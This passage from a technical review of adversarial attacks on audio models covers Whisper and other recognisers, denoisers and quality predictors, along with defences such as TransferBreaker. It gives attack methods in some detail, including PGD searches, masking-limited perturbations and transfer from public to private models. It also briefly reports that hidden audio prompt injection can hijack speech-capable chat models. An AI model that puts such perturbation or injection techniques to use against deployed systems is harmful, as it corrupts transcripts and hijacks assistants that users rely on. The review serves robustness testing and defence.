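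In one example, a perturbation confined to frequencies between 7,000 and 8,000 Hz, where people hear less well, reduced a speaker identifier's accuracy to 31.3%. Filtering out everything above 7,000 Hz raised accuracy to 79.3%, and lowering the cut-off to 6,500 Hz raised it to 92%. The full Fourier transform of any real sound also has a mirror symmetry, which one line of code can check for and which direct edits to a spectrogram usually break.

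Both defences work best against perturbations that were not designed to evade them. The researchers computed the high-frequency perturbations without the filter and confined them to the band it removes. Waveform perturbations always pass the symmetry check, and Travers and colleagues acknowledge that an adapted spectrogram edit can also pass it, though this requires a larger change.

Their own white-box attack, which limited the change to both the waveform and the spectrogram, also weakens the case for optimism. It brought accuracy down to 40% with only half the usual change to the spectrogram and about 1.25 times the usual change to the waveform. At a small peak bound, listeners rated the perturbed clips as normal almost as often as clean recordings. An attacker without access to the system needed perturbations 10 to 100 times larger. That matters for judging the risk of an attack, but a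 tester who owns the system has full access.

Travers and colleagues are right that the bare model can fail without the whole product failing, and WaveGuard's mel-spectrogram result supports them. But the 2026 codec results show that testing the whole pipeline can overstate its robustness if the search can't get useful gradients through it. Extra processing can also make recognition worse. At ε = 0.001, MP3 raised wav2vec 2.0's WER from 10.1% to 17.5%, probably because such heavy compression damaged the speech itself.

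## Whisper under worst-case and random noise

OpenAI released Whisper in 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of audio. Many earlier recognisers were trained on the 960 hours of audiobooks in LibriSpeech. Whisper handled unfamiliar recordings and background noise unusually well, but about a month after its release, Olivier and Raj found that this robustness did not extend to adversarial perturbations. Whisper now has newer versions and rivals, but the experiment is still one of the clearest comparisons of random and adversarial noise on the same models.

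### A quiet perturbation against loud white noise

Olivier and Raj tested nine Whisper models in five sizes, from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters, including English-only versions of the four smaller sizes. For comparison, they also tested a recogniser from the SpeechBrain toolkit. On 75 LibriSpeech clips, they ran untargeted PGD with a Euclidean bound that kept the SNR at 35 or 40 dB. The first setting is 30 dB in the paper's text but 35 dB in its table, and the figures below follow the table. As a control, they added white noise as loud as the speech (0 dB SNR).

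The large model's results were:

| Added sound | SNR | Amplitude as a share of the speech | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.6% |
| White noise | 0 dB | 100% | 32.6% |
| PGD | 35 dB | 1.8% | 45.3% |

The PGD perturbation had about 1/56 of the white noise's amplitude and about 1/3,200 of its energy, yet it caused a higher error rate (45.3% versus 32.6%). With only 75 clips, some of that gap could be chance, but even if the rates had been equal, PGD would have matched the white noise with about 1/56 of its amplitude.

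A 35 dB gap is unsurprising in theory, since the rough √d estimate from Fawzi and colleagues gives 52 dB for a ten-second clip at 16 kHz.

Whisper was robust to random noise. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* reports a WER of 35% for an older Transformer recogniser, and 63% for DeepSpeech2, under white noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. On speech with an RMS of 0.05, this noise gives an SNR of about 8 dB. With noise roughly 2.5 times as loud, Whisper's large model did about as well as the Transformer.

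### Choosing the random control

Random noise at the same SNR as the perturbation can serve as a control. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues used this control and rescaled each finished PGD perturbation to its full size limit. Any difference in damage then comes from the perturbation's shape rather than its size. But quiet random noise often does nothing measurable, so the comparison can't show how much louder the noise would have to be to do the same damage.

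Olivier and Raj's control answers that question better because the white noise was loud enough to do comparable damage. But at 0 dB the noise may also keep human listeners from understanding some words, so some of the errors may not reflect a weakness in Whisper. This doesn't explain the PGD result, because a listener would almost certainly still understand the words at 35 dB. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) treats 20 dB as a level that doesn't disturb human comprehension and 30 to 40 dB as a rough estimate of imperceptible noise, although masking experiments show that such estimates are unreliable for audibility.

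### Chosen sentences and the wrong language

Olivier and Raj could also make Whisper output a sentence of their choice, and they put the SNR of their perturbations at 35 to 45 dB overall. In their earlier experiments, two SpeechBrain Transformer recognisers trained on LibriSpeech produced the chosen sentence for all 100 test clips, at average SNRs of 37 and 40 dB. Whisper was trained on about 700 times as much data as these recognisers but had no obvious advantage against this kind of perturbation.

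More recently, *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* gave every clip its own randomly drawn target, and Whisper produced all of them exactly at matching precision.

The multilingual Whisper models identify the language before they transcribe, and Olivier and Raj found that causing an error in this step was a very easy way to degrade the transcript.

### Peak bounds and reported SNRs that don't match

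The 38 dB that Olivier and Raj reported for a peak bound of 0.005 is much higher than the bound suggests, and so is their figure for a second, smaller bound. The expected values below are for a perturbation that sits at the bound throughout, on speech with an RMS of 0.05:

| Peak bound | Expected SNR at the bound | Reported SNR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 20 dB | 38 dB |
| 0.0015 | 30.5 dB | 49 dB |

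Both reported figures are about 18 dB higher than expected, which suggests a common cause. An error in scaling or in the SNR formula would explain a constant gap. Perturbations far below the bound would too, but PGD with sign steps tends to push many samples close to the bound. The peak bounds are therefore more reliable than the reported SNRs for comparing these tests with others. The 35 dB result for the large model doesn't have this problem because the researchers set its Euclidean bound directly from the SNR.

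### Benchmarks on larger and newer recognisers

In *Speech Robust Bench*, Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) tested more than 20 recognisers under 114 kinds of disturbance. They ran PGD attacks at 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB and reported the average rise in WER. They also tested white noise at 0 to 30 dB, but divided those results by an estimate of how much the noise had reduced sound quality. The white-noise scores below can therefore be compared between models, but not with the PGD columns. TEDLIUM is a set of recorded TED talks.

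| Model | Parameters | Clean WER, LibriSpeech | White-noise score, LibriSpeech | Rise under PGD, LibriSpeech | Rise under PGD, TEDLIUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper base | 74 million | 5.9% | 11.0 | 96.7 points | 80.3 points |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 4.3% | 5.4 | 71.1 points | 69.8 points |
| Whisper medium | 769 million | 3.9% | 3.3 | 51.9 points | 61.3 points |
| Whisper large-v2 | 1,550 million | 3.9% | 3.5 | 43.6 points | 63.6 points |
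| Canary-1B | 1,000 million | 1.7% | 2.7 | 61.7 points | – |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 317 million | 3.0% | 28.2 | 44.3 points | 17.9 points |

Larger Whisper models did better on LibriSpeech, though the medium model slightly outperformed the large one on TEDLIUM. The large model's WER still rose by 43.6 points on English audiobooks and by 65.0 points on Spanish ones.

Shah and colleagues conclude that wav2vec models are the most robust to adversarial perturbations, even though white noise affects them badly. The table only partly supports this. On LibriSpeech, wav2vec 2.0 large and Whisper large-v2 were about equal under PGD, so wav2vec's entire advantage over that model comes from TEDLIUM. Canary has no PGD result on TEDLIUM, so its overall average isn't comparable with the others.

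A weak search could also explain some of the low figures, since the choice of loss alone made a large difference on wav2vec 2.0 in the experiment by Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues. Shah and colleagues' results for Whisper look low as well. They raised the large model's WER by an average of 43.6 points over four settings, while Olivier and Raj raised it by 43.7 points at 35 dB alone, and three of the four settings allowed louder perturbations than that. Even if the quietest setting had added no errors, the other three would have averaged only 58 points. The two papers used different versions of the large model, which may explain part of the gap, but a stronger search would probably have found more failures.

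The benchmark's results also differ from earlier work on which design is more robust. Shah and colleagues found that CTC models, which score characters frame by frame, resisted PGD better than encoder-decoder models like Whisper, which write the transcript one piece at a time. The earlier SpeechBrain experiments showed the opposite, but Olivier and Raj suspected that the deeper encoder-decoders only looked robust because their gradients were less useful to the attack. Carlini and Wagner's targeted method succeeded on every clip against the Transformer encoder-decoder that had held up better under PGD, which supports this suspicion.

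Shah and colleagues also computed a single perturbation meant to work on any clip. On LibriSpeech, it raised WER by 3.4 points for Whisper large-v2 but by 29.0 for wav2vec 2.0 large. These figures are relevant when the same disturbance will affect many recordings, but they don't show the worst case for an individual clip.

Recognisers have continued to improve against random noise. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) tested two newer models on LibriSpeech with added music and background noise. At 0 dB, Canary's WER was 5.08% and Parakeet's was 4.82%. At −5 dB, where the added sound was louder than the speech, they rose to 19.38% and 12.21%. Canary did slightly better at 25 dB than at 100 dB (2.01% against 2.18%), perhaps because its training data contained background noise. These results are weak evidence of worst-case robustness. Earlier Canary and Parakeet models were also among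 the best in white noise, yet PGD raised their WER by about 62 to 71 points in Shah and colleagues' tests.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* that speech-capable chat models are also vulnerable to hidden audio.

### From a public model to a private one

Many organisations fine-tune a public recogniser such as Whisper on their own recordings and keep the new weights private. An outsider can't compute gradients through the private model, but can use the public one to compute perturbations and hope that they also work on the private model.

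In the earlier SpeechBrain experiments, PGD perturbations computed on one wav2vec 2.0 model at 25 dB gave another a WER of 80% when both were fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. In two tests between recognisers that shared no pretrained network, the WERs were 14% and 34%. Perturbations computed on the pretrained network alone, without any transcripts, also harmed both fine-tuned versions but had little effect on most other models.

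In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale. They fine-tuned four public models, including Whisper medium and Whisper large-v3-turbo, on about 30 hours each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They computed perturbations on the public models with 50 steps of PGD at a minimum SNR of 27 dB, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned models. Average WER rose from 16.4% to 92.6%.

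Random noise did far less damage than adversarial perturbations. Babble at 15 dB raised the Polish Whisper medium model's word error rate from 9.6% to 12.9%. The perturbations, which were generated with a different model, raised it to 86.7%, even though their amplitude was at most a quarter of the babble's.

When Nafez and colleagues increased the Polish fine-tuning data from 30 to 1,000 hours of parliamentary speech, WER on perturbed audio fell by only 4 or 5 points, to about 82%. Putting a standard denoiser in front of the fine-tuned Whisper medium model reduced its WER on perturbed Polish from 86.7% to 64.2%. A stronger purifier reduced it to 51.8% but raised WER on clean speech to 23.1%.

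The type of error depends on the recogniser's design. A perturbed Whisper model may repeat itself or produce fluent text unrelated to the audio. In one example, a Portuguese sentence about a late train was transcribed as a subtitle credit and a thank-you for watching. Such insertions can push WER above 100%. CTC models tend to break words into misspelt fragments. Their WER can also exceed 100%, but their output stays closer to the original audio. Differences in WER between the two designs therefore partly reflect how much extra text each produces.

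### Training against the public model's perturbations

Nafez and colleagues argue that ordinary adversarial training asks too much of a recogniser, because it has to resist every harmful direction when an outsider can find only some of them. Their method, TransferBreaker, concentrates on perturbations that work on the public model:

1. Start with two copies of the public model. Freeze one and fine-tune the other.
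2. For each perturbation, choose at random between two searches. One uses only the frozen model's gradient. The other starts mostly with that gradient and gradually adds the fine-tuned model's, until the two have equal weight.
3. Train the second copy to transcribe both the clean and the perturbed speech correctly.
4. Penalise any difference between its internal representation of the perturbed clip and the frozen model's representation of the clean clip.

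The total loss is

ℓ(f(x), y) + 4 · ℓ(f(x + δ), y) + 2.5 · ‖h(x + δ) − h₀(x)‖² / d

Here ℓ is the usual transcription loss, f is the model in training, and h and h₀ are the encoder outputs of the trained and frozen copies, each with d values. For Whisper medium, one pass through the data took 5.2 hours with this method, 2.9 with ordinary adversarial training, and 0.4 with normal fine-tuning.

The perturbation budget was 22 dB in training and 27 dB in testing, which limits the peak to 7.9% and 4.5% of the speech RMS, respectively. Nafez and colleagues say they used a larger budget in training because training examples don't need to be quiet as long as the model still transcribes clean speech well, and because the extra amplitude makes up for a search of only 10 steps. At 27 dB, computed quality scores suggested that the speech stayed intelligible, though the researchers acknowledge that the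 noise may be faintly audible in pauses.

They also tested the Polish versions of Whisper medium and wav2vec 2.0 at 17, 22, 27, 32 and 37 dB, a tenfold range in amplitude, and report that TransferBreaker stayed robust at every level. The paper plots these results but gives exact error rates only for the standard 27 dB test, where Whisper medium's WER was 86.7% after normal fine-tuning and 24.2% with TransferBreaker.

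### Transfer tests and white-box tests

TransferBreaker appears much more or less robust depending on where the perturbations come from. The table lists WERs for Polish Whisper medium at 27 dB. The "imitation" is a model that an informed outsider trains on public audiobooks, using the same defence.

| Training | Clean speech | Perturbed using the public model | Perturbed using an imitation | Perturbed using the model itself |
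|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal fine-tuning | 9.6% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 12.9% | 44.0% | – | 57.0% |
| Public-model perturbations only | 11.0% | 22.4% | 57.6% | 65.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 12.0% | 24.2% | 44.1% | 57.5% |

Training on the public model's perturbations alone gave the best result against those perturbations and the worst in the white-box test. TransferBreaker did slightly worse against those perturbations but better against the other two kinds. In the white-box test, it was no better than ordinary adversarial training.

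The choice of search mattered less. For Portuguese Whisper medium, perturbations from 1,000 steps of plain PGD on the public model gave TransferBreaker a WER of 25.3%, compared with 21.7% for the paper's main 50-step search.

The transfer results matter to an organisation worried about outsiders, but the 24.2% figure mostly reflects how poorly the public model's perturbations transfer. An organisation testing its own model has the weights and can run the white-box search, which shows that a perturbation with less than a twentieth of the speech's amplitude can still produce a WER of 57.5%.

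Both white-box figures also apply only to peak-bounded changes to the waveform. On Whisper small, Liao and colleagues found that adversarial training almost completely stopped one attack that had produced a WER of 99.52% on the unprotected model. It protected much less against their edits to a speech model's internal features, and these edits kept error rates high on every defended version they tested.

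## Speech denoisers and speech quality predictors

A speech denoiser takes a noisy recording and returns a cleaner one. Video-call software already uses such models, and hearing aids may do so in the future. Because a denoiser outputs sound rather than a label that is right or wrong, the tester has to choose a metric for the damage. A search for perturbations that worsen this metric may, if taken far enough, find outputs that score very badly but still sound fine.

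### Choosing a measure of damage

Mean squared error, the average squared difference between two waveforms, is the obvious candidate, but it depends heavily on timing. If a denoiser returns a perfect 500 Hz tone one millisecond late, the waveform is inverted and the error is four times what silence would give. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in practice, adversarial searches often produced a large squared error just by making the denoiser leave the background noise in, with the words still clear.

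They used short-time objective intelligibility (STOI) instead. Taal, Hendriks and colleagues (2011), in *An Algorithm for Intelligibility Prediction of Time–Frequency Weighted Noisy Speech*, designed it to predict how well listeners will understand processed speech. It needs the clean original for comparison:

1. Resample both recordings to 10,000 samples a second, and drop the frames where the clean speech is more than 40 dB below its loudest frame.
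2. Split the rest into 15 frequency bands, centred from 150 Hz to about 4,300 Hz, and note the level in each band every 12.8 milliseconds.
3. Take 30 successive levels (384 milliseconds) from the same band of both recordings. Rescale the processed levels to match the clean ones overall, and cap any that are still far too high.
4. Compute the correlation between the two sets of levels, then average the correlations over all bands and times.

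The STOI score lies between −1 and 1, and is close to 1 when the loudness in every band rises and falls as it does in the clean speech. A delay of a millisecond hardly affects it. In three listening tests, Taal and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 between the share of words people understood and the share predicted from STOI. To predict that share, they had to convert the score using a different curve for each set of test sentences. The tests covered only noisy speech and speech filtered to reduce noise, so they don't show how STOI behaves on the stranger sounds that an adversarial search can produce.

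Schwarzer and colleagues also considered neural measures of damage, including Whisper's word error rate and the quality predictors DNSMOS and NISQA. These worked reasonably well for checking finished results but badly as objectives for the search. The search found ways to make the denoiser output noise that fooled the measuring network without making the speech unintelligible.

### Four denoisers and a limit below the masking threshold

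The researchers tested four open-source denoisers. Demucs works directly on waveforms, while Full-SubNet+, FRCRN and MP-SENet work on spectrograms. The search was PGD with the goal of lowering the STOI between the denoiser's output and the clean speech. After each step, it computed the perturbation's spectrogram D and turned down every cell that was over the limit:

D(m, k) ← D(m, k) · min(1, 10^((θ(m, k) − P(m, k))/20))

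Here P is the cell's level and θ its masking threshold, both in decibels. A cell 12 dB over the limit keeps a quarter of its amplitude, and its phase doesn't change. The paper treats the result as always within the limit, although overlapping frames could push some cells slightly over it again when the edited table is converted back to a waveform.

Schwarzer and colleagues computed the thresholds with the same kind of masking model that Qin and colleagues used, but made two main changes. They included masking over time, up to 100 milliseconds after a loud sound and up to 20 milliseconds before it. They also lowered every threshold by 12 dB, which cuts the allowed amplitude to a quarter, because listeners had still heard earlier perturbations made with masking thresholds.

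They used 20 clips of read speech for each combination of denoiser, background noise level and room echo. The clips lasted ten seconds, or five for MP-SENet, which needed too much memory. Each search ran for about an hour on one graphics card, which allowed between 5,000 and 20,000 steps depending on the denoiser. As a check, they also gave every denoiser 5,000 steps in one setting, with echo and background noise at an SNR of 30 dB. The table gives the STOI of the output minus the STOI of the input, so a positive number means the denoiser helped.

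| Denoiser | Parameters | Change in STOI, no perturbation | Change in STOI, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demucs | 33.5 million | +0.031 | −1.082 |
| FRCRN | 10.3 million | +0.057 | −1.034 |
| MP-SENet | 2.3 million | +0.036 | −1.258 |
| Full-SubNet+ | 8.7 million | +0.035 | −0.338 |

STOI is near 0 for unrelated sounds and can't exceed 1. It can therefore fall by more than 1 only if the output's STOI is negative, which means that the output's bands tend to get louder where the clean speech gets quieter. For three of the denoisers, the average fall was more than 1. Speech is probably unintelligible well before STOI falls that far, so MP-SENet's larger fall doesn't necessarily mean that its output sounds worse than that of the other two.

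The main experiments gave similar results in nearly every setting. In one setting, the recordings had no echo, and their background noise was practically silent, at an SNR of 70 dB. Such recordings need almost no denoising and have almost no noise to mask the perturbation, yet the search still made three of the four denoisers output gibberish.

### What 15 listeners heard

Schwarzer and colleagues asked 15 audio and multimedia researchers at an industrial lab to transcribe 18 five-second clips. Six were perturbed inputs, six were the denoisers' outputs for unperturbed speech, and six were their outputs for perturbed speech. Word accuracy was close to zero for the outputs from perturbed speech and at least 46 percentage points higher for each of the other two groups, using the lower end of the 95% interval. People could therefore still understand the perturbed recordings before the denoisers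 processed them.

In an ABX test with 12 pairs of clips, the same listeners correctly told perturbed inputs from clean ones 59% of the time on average. If they guessed whenever they heard no difference, they heard a difference in about 18% of trials. The researchers found that this was not significantly better than guessing, but they used a conservative statistical test that accounted for everyone hearing the same 12 pairs. If all 180 answers had been independent, 59% would have been clearly better than chance. Results varied a lot between listeners and between clips, so some of the perturbations were probably audible to some people.

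The study left out Full-SubNet+ and used only recordings with echo, at background SNRs of 30 and 50 dB. The transcription task had one clip for each combination of denoiser, noise level and clip type. The perturbations were quieter than those in the table, with thresholds lowered by 16 dB instead of 12, so the 59% doesn't directly measure how audible the main experiments' perturbations were.

### Tighter thresholds and added noise

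To measure how much making the perturbation quieter weakened the attack, the researchers repeated the search with the masking thresholds lowered by 8, 12 and 16 dB. The 16 dB setting also assumed that masking fades twice as fast after a loud sound. In a sample they listened to themselves, the 8 dB version crackled, but the crackling disappeared at the lower thresholds. Lowering the thresholds weakened the attack mostly in recordings with little noise or echo, which have less sound to mask the perturbation. Averaged over all conditions, the attack still did substantial damage at the 16 dB setting.

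On a single clip with Demucs, the search lowered STOI by about 1.4 using Qin and colleagues' original masking thresholds, compared with 1.1 for the full method, but the original thresholds gave the most audible artefacts. Without masking over time, the search could match the full method only when the thresholds were lowered by 8.4 dB instead of 12 dB. Including masking over time therefore allowed the thresholds to be about 3.6 dB lower for the same result.

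The researchers also tried a simple defence, adding white noise to the perturbed recording before passing it to the denoiser. Noise at 15 dB removed much of the perturbation's effect, while noise at 0 dB helped less and damaged the speech as well. No level fully restored the denoisers' normal performance, and the levels that helped most were loud enough to make denoising worse. The search for perturbations did not account for the added noise, so the experiment measures only how well existing perturbations survive it. A search that averaged over many noisy copies might find perturbations that survive better.

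### Chosen words, unknown words and unknown models

Making a denoiser output a particular sentence was much harder than making it output gibberish. The search was set up to raise the output's STOI against a target recording and lower it against the original. It succeeded by that measure, with some outputs scoring above 0.5 against the target, but a listener could make out at most a faint, robotic hint of the target words. A high STOI therefore didn't guarantee intelligible speech, although a low one had been good evidence of unintelligible speech. Even this limited success required a target recording of the same speaker, since other voices and synthetic speech didn't work.

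A single perturbation for many sentences also failed, causing only a slight loss of quality. The researchers kept the room and the background noise the same for every sentence to make the task as easy as they could, but the perturbation had to stay under the lowest threshold across all the sentences.

The perturbations didn't transfer either, and the other denoisers still improved STOI by 0.03 to 0.08. The researchers then computed perturbations on two versions of Demucs together, with thresholds 12 dB higher, and tried them on a third version. The output got somewhat worse but stayed intelligible. Someone without access to the model would struggle to use these perturbations, but anyone can download the weights of open-source denoisers.

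### Exploding gradients in Full-SubNet+

Full-SubNet+ looks by far the most robust denoiser in the table, but Schwarzer and colleagues attribute this to its gradients, whose length often grew to 10³⁰ or more during the search.

Backpropagation multiplies one factor for each layer or time step it passes through. If the factors average 1.2, the product reaches 10³⁰ after about 380 steps. The researchers rescaled every long gradient to a length of 10, which normally keeps a search stable but didn't solve the problem here. Measuring a gradient's length requires squaring its values, and the squares of values this large can exceed the maximum for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, about 3 × 10³⁸. Rescaling also can't fix a gradient that points in a useless direction.

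None of this is evidence of robustness. If a gradient that large were accurate, a tiny change in the sound could transform the output. If it's a numerical error, it can't be used to judge how the denoiser responds. More searching also seemed to help the attack. Full-SubNet+'s figure was −0.49 with 20,000 steps in the main experiment, rather than −0.34, though the two figures may come from different recording conditions.

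Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that unusable gradients were common in defences for image classifiers. They divide them into three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the model includes a step that can't be differentiated.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the model uses random numbers.
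- Exploding or vanishing gradients come from very long chains of computation.

Seven of the nine defences they examined relied on one of these. With better searches, they broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partially.

They also list signs that a search is failing. Two of them take little extra work to check: a single large step does more damage than many small ones, or random sampling finds failures the gradient search missed. But the absence of these signs doesn't prove the gradients are good. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, built a counterexample that passed all five usual checks even though its apparent robustness came mainly from bad gradients.

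A test that finds no perturbation therefore needs evidence that its search could have found one. For Full-SubNet+, a tester could replace the unstable part with a smoother approximation when computing gradients, or use a search without gradients. Schwarzer and colleagues call the protection easy to overcome, citing the work on images, but they didn't overcome it themselves. Perturbations made for the other three denoisers didn't affect Full-SubNet+ either. Its robustness remains unknown, and the −0.34 is only the most damage this search did in 5,000 steps.

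### Replacing one sentence with another

In *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025) had more success with chosen sentences. They trained three denoisers with the same basic network. The first predicts the clean spectrogram directly, and the second predicts a mask that is multiplied with the noisy spectrogram. The third is a diffusion model, which starts from the noisy recording with random noise added and removes the noise over 25 steps, adding a little new randomness at each step.

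The search ran for 150 steps on each of 100 pairs of a noisy recording and a clean target sentence, minimising the squared error between the denoiser's output and the target. Squared error works better when minimised than when maximised, because an output with almost no error must sound like the target, but one with a large error may still be perfectly intelligible.

Two settings limited the perturbation: a Euclidean bound ε on its spectrogram, and the soft masking limit from the Kaldi experiments, with a tolerance λ in decibels. In the table, a low WER means Whisper transcribed the output as the target sentence. POLQA is a computed quality score that compares the perturbed recording with the original, and a higher value means a less noticeable change.

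| Denoiser | Limits | WER against the target | SNR of the perturbation | POLQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | none | 2% | −2.9 dB | 1.34 |
| Direct | λ = 20, ε = 10 | 20% | 12.9 dB | 3.19 |
| Mask | λ = 20, ε = 10 | 23% | 12.9 dB | 3.14 |
| Diffusion | λ = 20, ε = 10 | 80% | 7.9 dB | 2.80 |
| Diffusion | none | 47% | −11.0 dB | 1.12 |

With the limits in place, the two predictive denoisers usually produced the target sentence. The 20% average probably understates the attack's reliability, because the standard deviation was about 100 percentage points and a few very bad transcripts could account for much of the average. But the perturbation's amplitude was nearly a quarter of the recording's, and the paper has no listening test. On the direct model, reducing ε to 3 raised the SNR to 32.5 dB and the WER to 117%, so the attack no longer worked.

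The masking limit mattered just as much. With λ = 0, the strictest setting, the direct model's word error rate was 137%. Inserting a sentence required a tolerance of 10 dB or more, while Schwarzer and colleagues could destroy speech with thresholds lowered by 12 dB. The two experiments used different denoisers and very different numbers of steps, but the gap is similar to the one between silencing speech and inserting a sentence on DeepSpeech.

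### Does random sampling protect a denoiser?

Makarov and colleagues conclude that diffusion denoisers are inherently more robust, partly because of their random sampling. To test the effect of randomness, they fixed the random numbers so that the denoiser stayed the same at every step of the search. With no limit on the perturbation, this lowered the WER against the target from 47% to 27%, so randomness had made the attack harder.

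The unlimited test also gives a reason to doubt the search. A tester with no limit can subtract the original recording and add the target sentence. The denoiser then receives clean speech, which it should return almost unchanged. If the two recordings are equally loud and unrelated, this perturbation has an SNR of about −3 dB, close to the −2.9 dB that the search found for the direct model. For the diffusion model, the search missed this much easier solution, even with the random numbers frozen. The perturbations it found were 3.5 times as loud as the original recording, and the output still had almost half the words wrong.

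The number of sampling steps had a similar effect. With 15 steps instead of 25, the WER fell to 22%, and with 35 it rose to 57%. More steps may make the denoiser more robust, but they also lengthen the chain of computation and make the gradient harder to use.

Research on images separates the two explanations more clearly. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, used a diffusion model to clean up the input to an image classifier. Under PGD, the classifier's accuracy was 71.9% with fresh random numbers on every run. A search that averaged its gradient over many random draws cut this to 59.3%, and one that used the same frozen numbers as the final test cut it to 23.7%. The perturbations computed for two different draws had a correlation of only 0.08, so a perturbation that worked for one draw had little effect on another. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based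 Adversarial Purification* (2023) had already reduced the measured accuracy of one such defence from the 70.64% originally reported to 46.84% by computing gradients through the whole diffusion process.

Liu and Wei count only the 23.7% as genuine robustness and attribute the rest to a harder search. This may be too strict for a product that draws new random numbers each time, since an attacker can't know them in advance. Such a product is vulnerable only to perturbations that work across many draws, much as a recording played aloud has to work in many rooms. But testing for those perturbations requires a search that can find them. Since the search in the denoiser experiment failed even without a limit, its results can't show how much of the diffusion model's apparent robustness is real.

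### Fooling a quality predictor

Researchers often judge denoisers and speech synthesisers with UTMOS, a neural network that predicts the rating from 1 to 5 that listeners would give a clip. Testing such a model is harder than testing a speech recogniser because a perturbation can change the right answer, as when added noise makes a clip sound worse and its score should fall. Huang and Toda therefore looked for two kinds of failure, starting from 30 clean clips that UTMOS rated between 4 and 5.

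The first search made the clip as different as possible while keeping its score. With g for UTMOS and x₀ for the original, it minimised

λ · |g(x) − g(x₀)| − ‖x − x₀‖₂

Unlike PGD, this method has no perturbation budget, and the weight λ sets how strongly the search preserves the score. The search succeeded whether it changed the waveform, a mel spectrogram or EnCodec's internal representation. On the waveform, the first step added loud white noise and the score fell sharply. Later steps adjusted the noise until UTMOS rated the clip highly again, although it still sounded terrible. Random noise always lowered the score. The evidence that these clips sounded bad comes from the researchers' own listening and from PESQ, an older formula that compares a clip with its clean original.

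The second search tried to lower the score without making the clip sound worse. Fourteen listeners rated ten clips of each version:

| Version | UTMOS | PESQ | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.30 | 4.50 | 4.46 |
| Random noise | 2.51 | 1.32 | 2.01 |
| Waveform search, weaker change | 3.12 | 3.58 | 3.61 |
| Waveform search, stronger change | 1.50 | 2.35 | 2.69 |
| EnCodec search, weaker change | 2.01 | 3.41 | 3.50 |
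| EnCodec search, stronger change | 1.36 | 3.21 | 3.11 |

Listeners rated every perturbed version below the original, so this search never fully succeeded. But UTMOS overestimated the damage and ranked the versions in the wrong order. Listeners rated the strongly changed EnCodec clips 1.1 points higher than those with random noise, while UTMOS scored them 1.15 points lower.

### Using learned scores to judge perturbed audio

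Huang and Toda conclude that UTMOS is particularly unreliable as a training goal, but they still accept it, with caution, for evaluating systems not tuned to it. The same distinction applies to adversarial tests. A search that uses a learned score can find errors in the score instead of failures in the denoiser, as happened with DNSMOS, NISQA and Whisper in the denoiser experiments.

Other predictors have the same weakness to different degrees. Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, trained attackers to raise a predictor's score without improving the speech, using only the scores it returned. They counted an attack as successful if the score rose by more than 0.3 and at least one other measure got worse. When the attackers made changes of one fixed size to EnCodec's representation of the audio, they succeeded on 90% of clips for NISQA, 21% for SSL-MOS,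 14% for DNSMOS and 6% for UTMOS.

The low success rates are weak evidence of robustness. Five attackers that differed only in their random starting point succeeded between 0% and 38% of the time against the same predictor. White-box PGD with a peak bound of 0.002 succeeded against SSL-MOS on 99.9% of clips, and the 6% figure for UTMOS comes only from the milder attack.

Checking the result with a second learned score may not help, because two predictors can evidently share some errors. Alavi and Williamson report that the PGD perturbations also raised UTMOS by 0.80, although adding noise to speech shouldn't improve its quality.

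Learned scores also lose accuracy when the differences between clips are small. Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, measured how often a predictor preferred the same clip as listeners. UTMOS agreed with listeners 89% of the time on synthetic speech with obvious flaws but only 51% on clean commercial speech, where guessing would give 50%. Predictors did detect random noise added to a clean clip, ranking the original higher 98% of the time at an SNR of 25 dB. But this noise is louder than many of the perturbations in speech tests, and it isn't shaped to avoid notice. An unchanged quality score is therefore poor evidence that a perturbation is inaudible, especially if the search for the perturbation used that score.

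## Sound classifiers, filter perturbations and adversarial training

Nearly all the perturbations described so far add something to a recording. But every microphone, loudspeaker and room also makes some frequencies louder and others quieter, and a classifier may fail on an unfamiliar device even without extra noise. In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026) searched for the most harmful change of this kind. They also trained classifiers to withstand such changes at ten different sizes, which shows the benefits and drawbacks of adversarial training.

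### One gain for each frequency band

Their filter is a list of gains h, one for each band of a mel spectrogram. A gain of 1 leaves a band unchanged, and the perturbation budget keeps every gain between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The gains stay constant over time. The search is a version of PGD:

1. Set all the gains to 1.
2. Multiply each band of the spectrogram by its gain, run the classifier, and compute the gradient gᵢⱼ of the loss for every band i and frame j.
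3. Add up the gradients along each band and move its gain by a fixed step α: hᵢ ← clip(hᵢ + α · sign(Σⱼ gᵢⱼ)). The clip keeps the gain inside the budget.
4. Repeat until the classifier gives a wrong answer or the steps run out.

The search can change only 128 numbers for one classifier and 64 for the other. An ordinary attack on a spectrogram with 128 bands and 500 frames could change each of its 64,000 cells separately.

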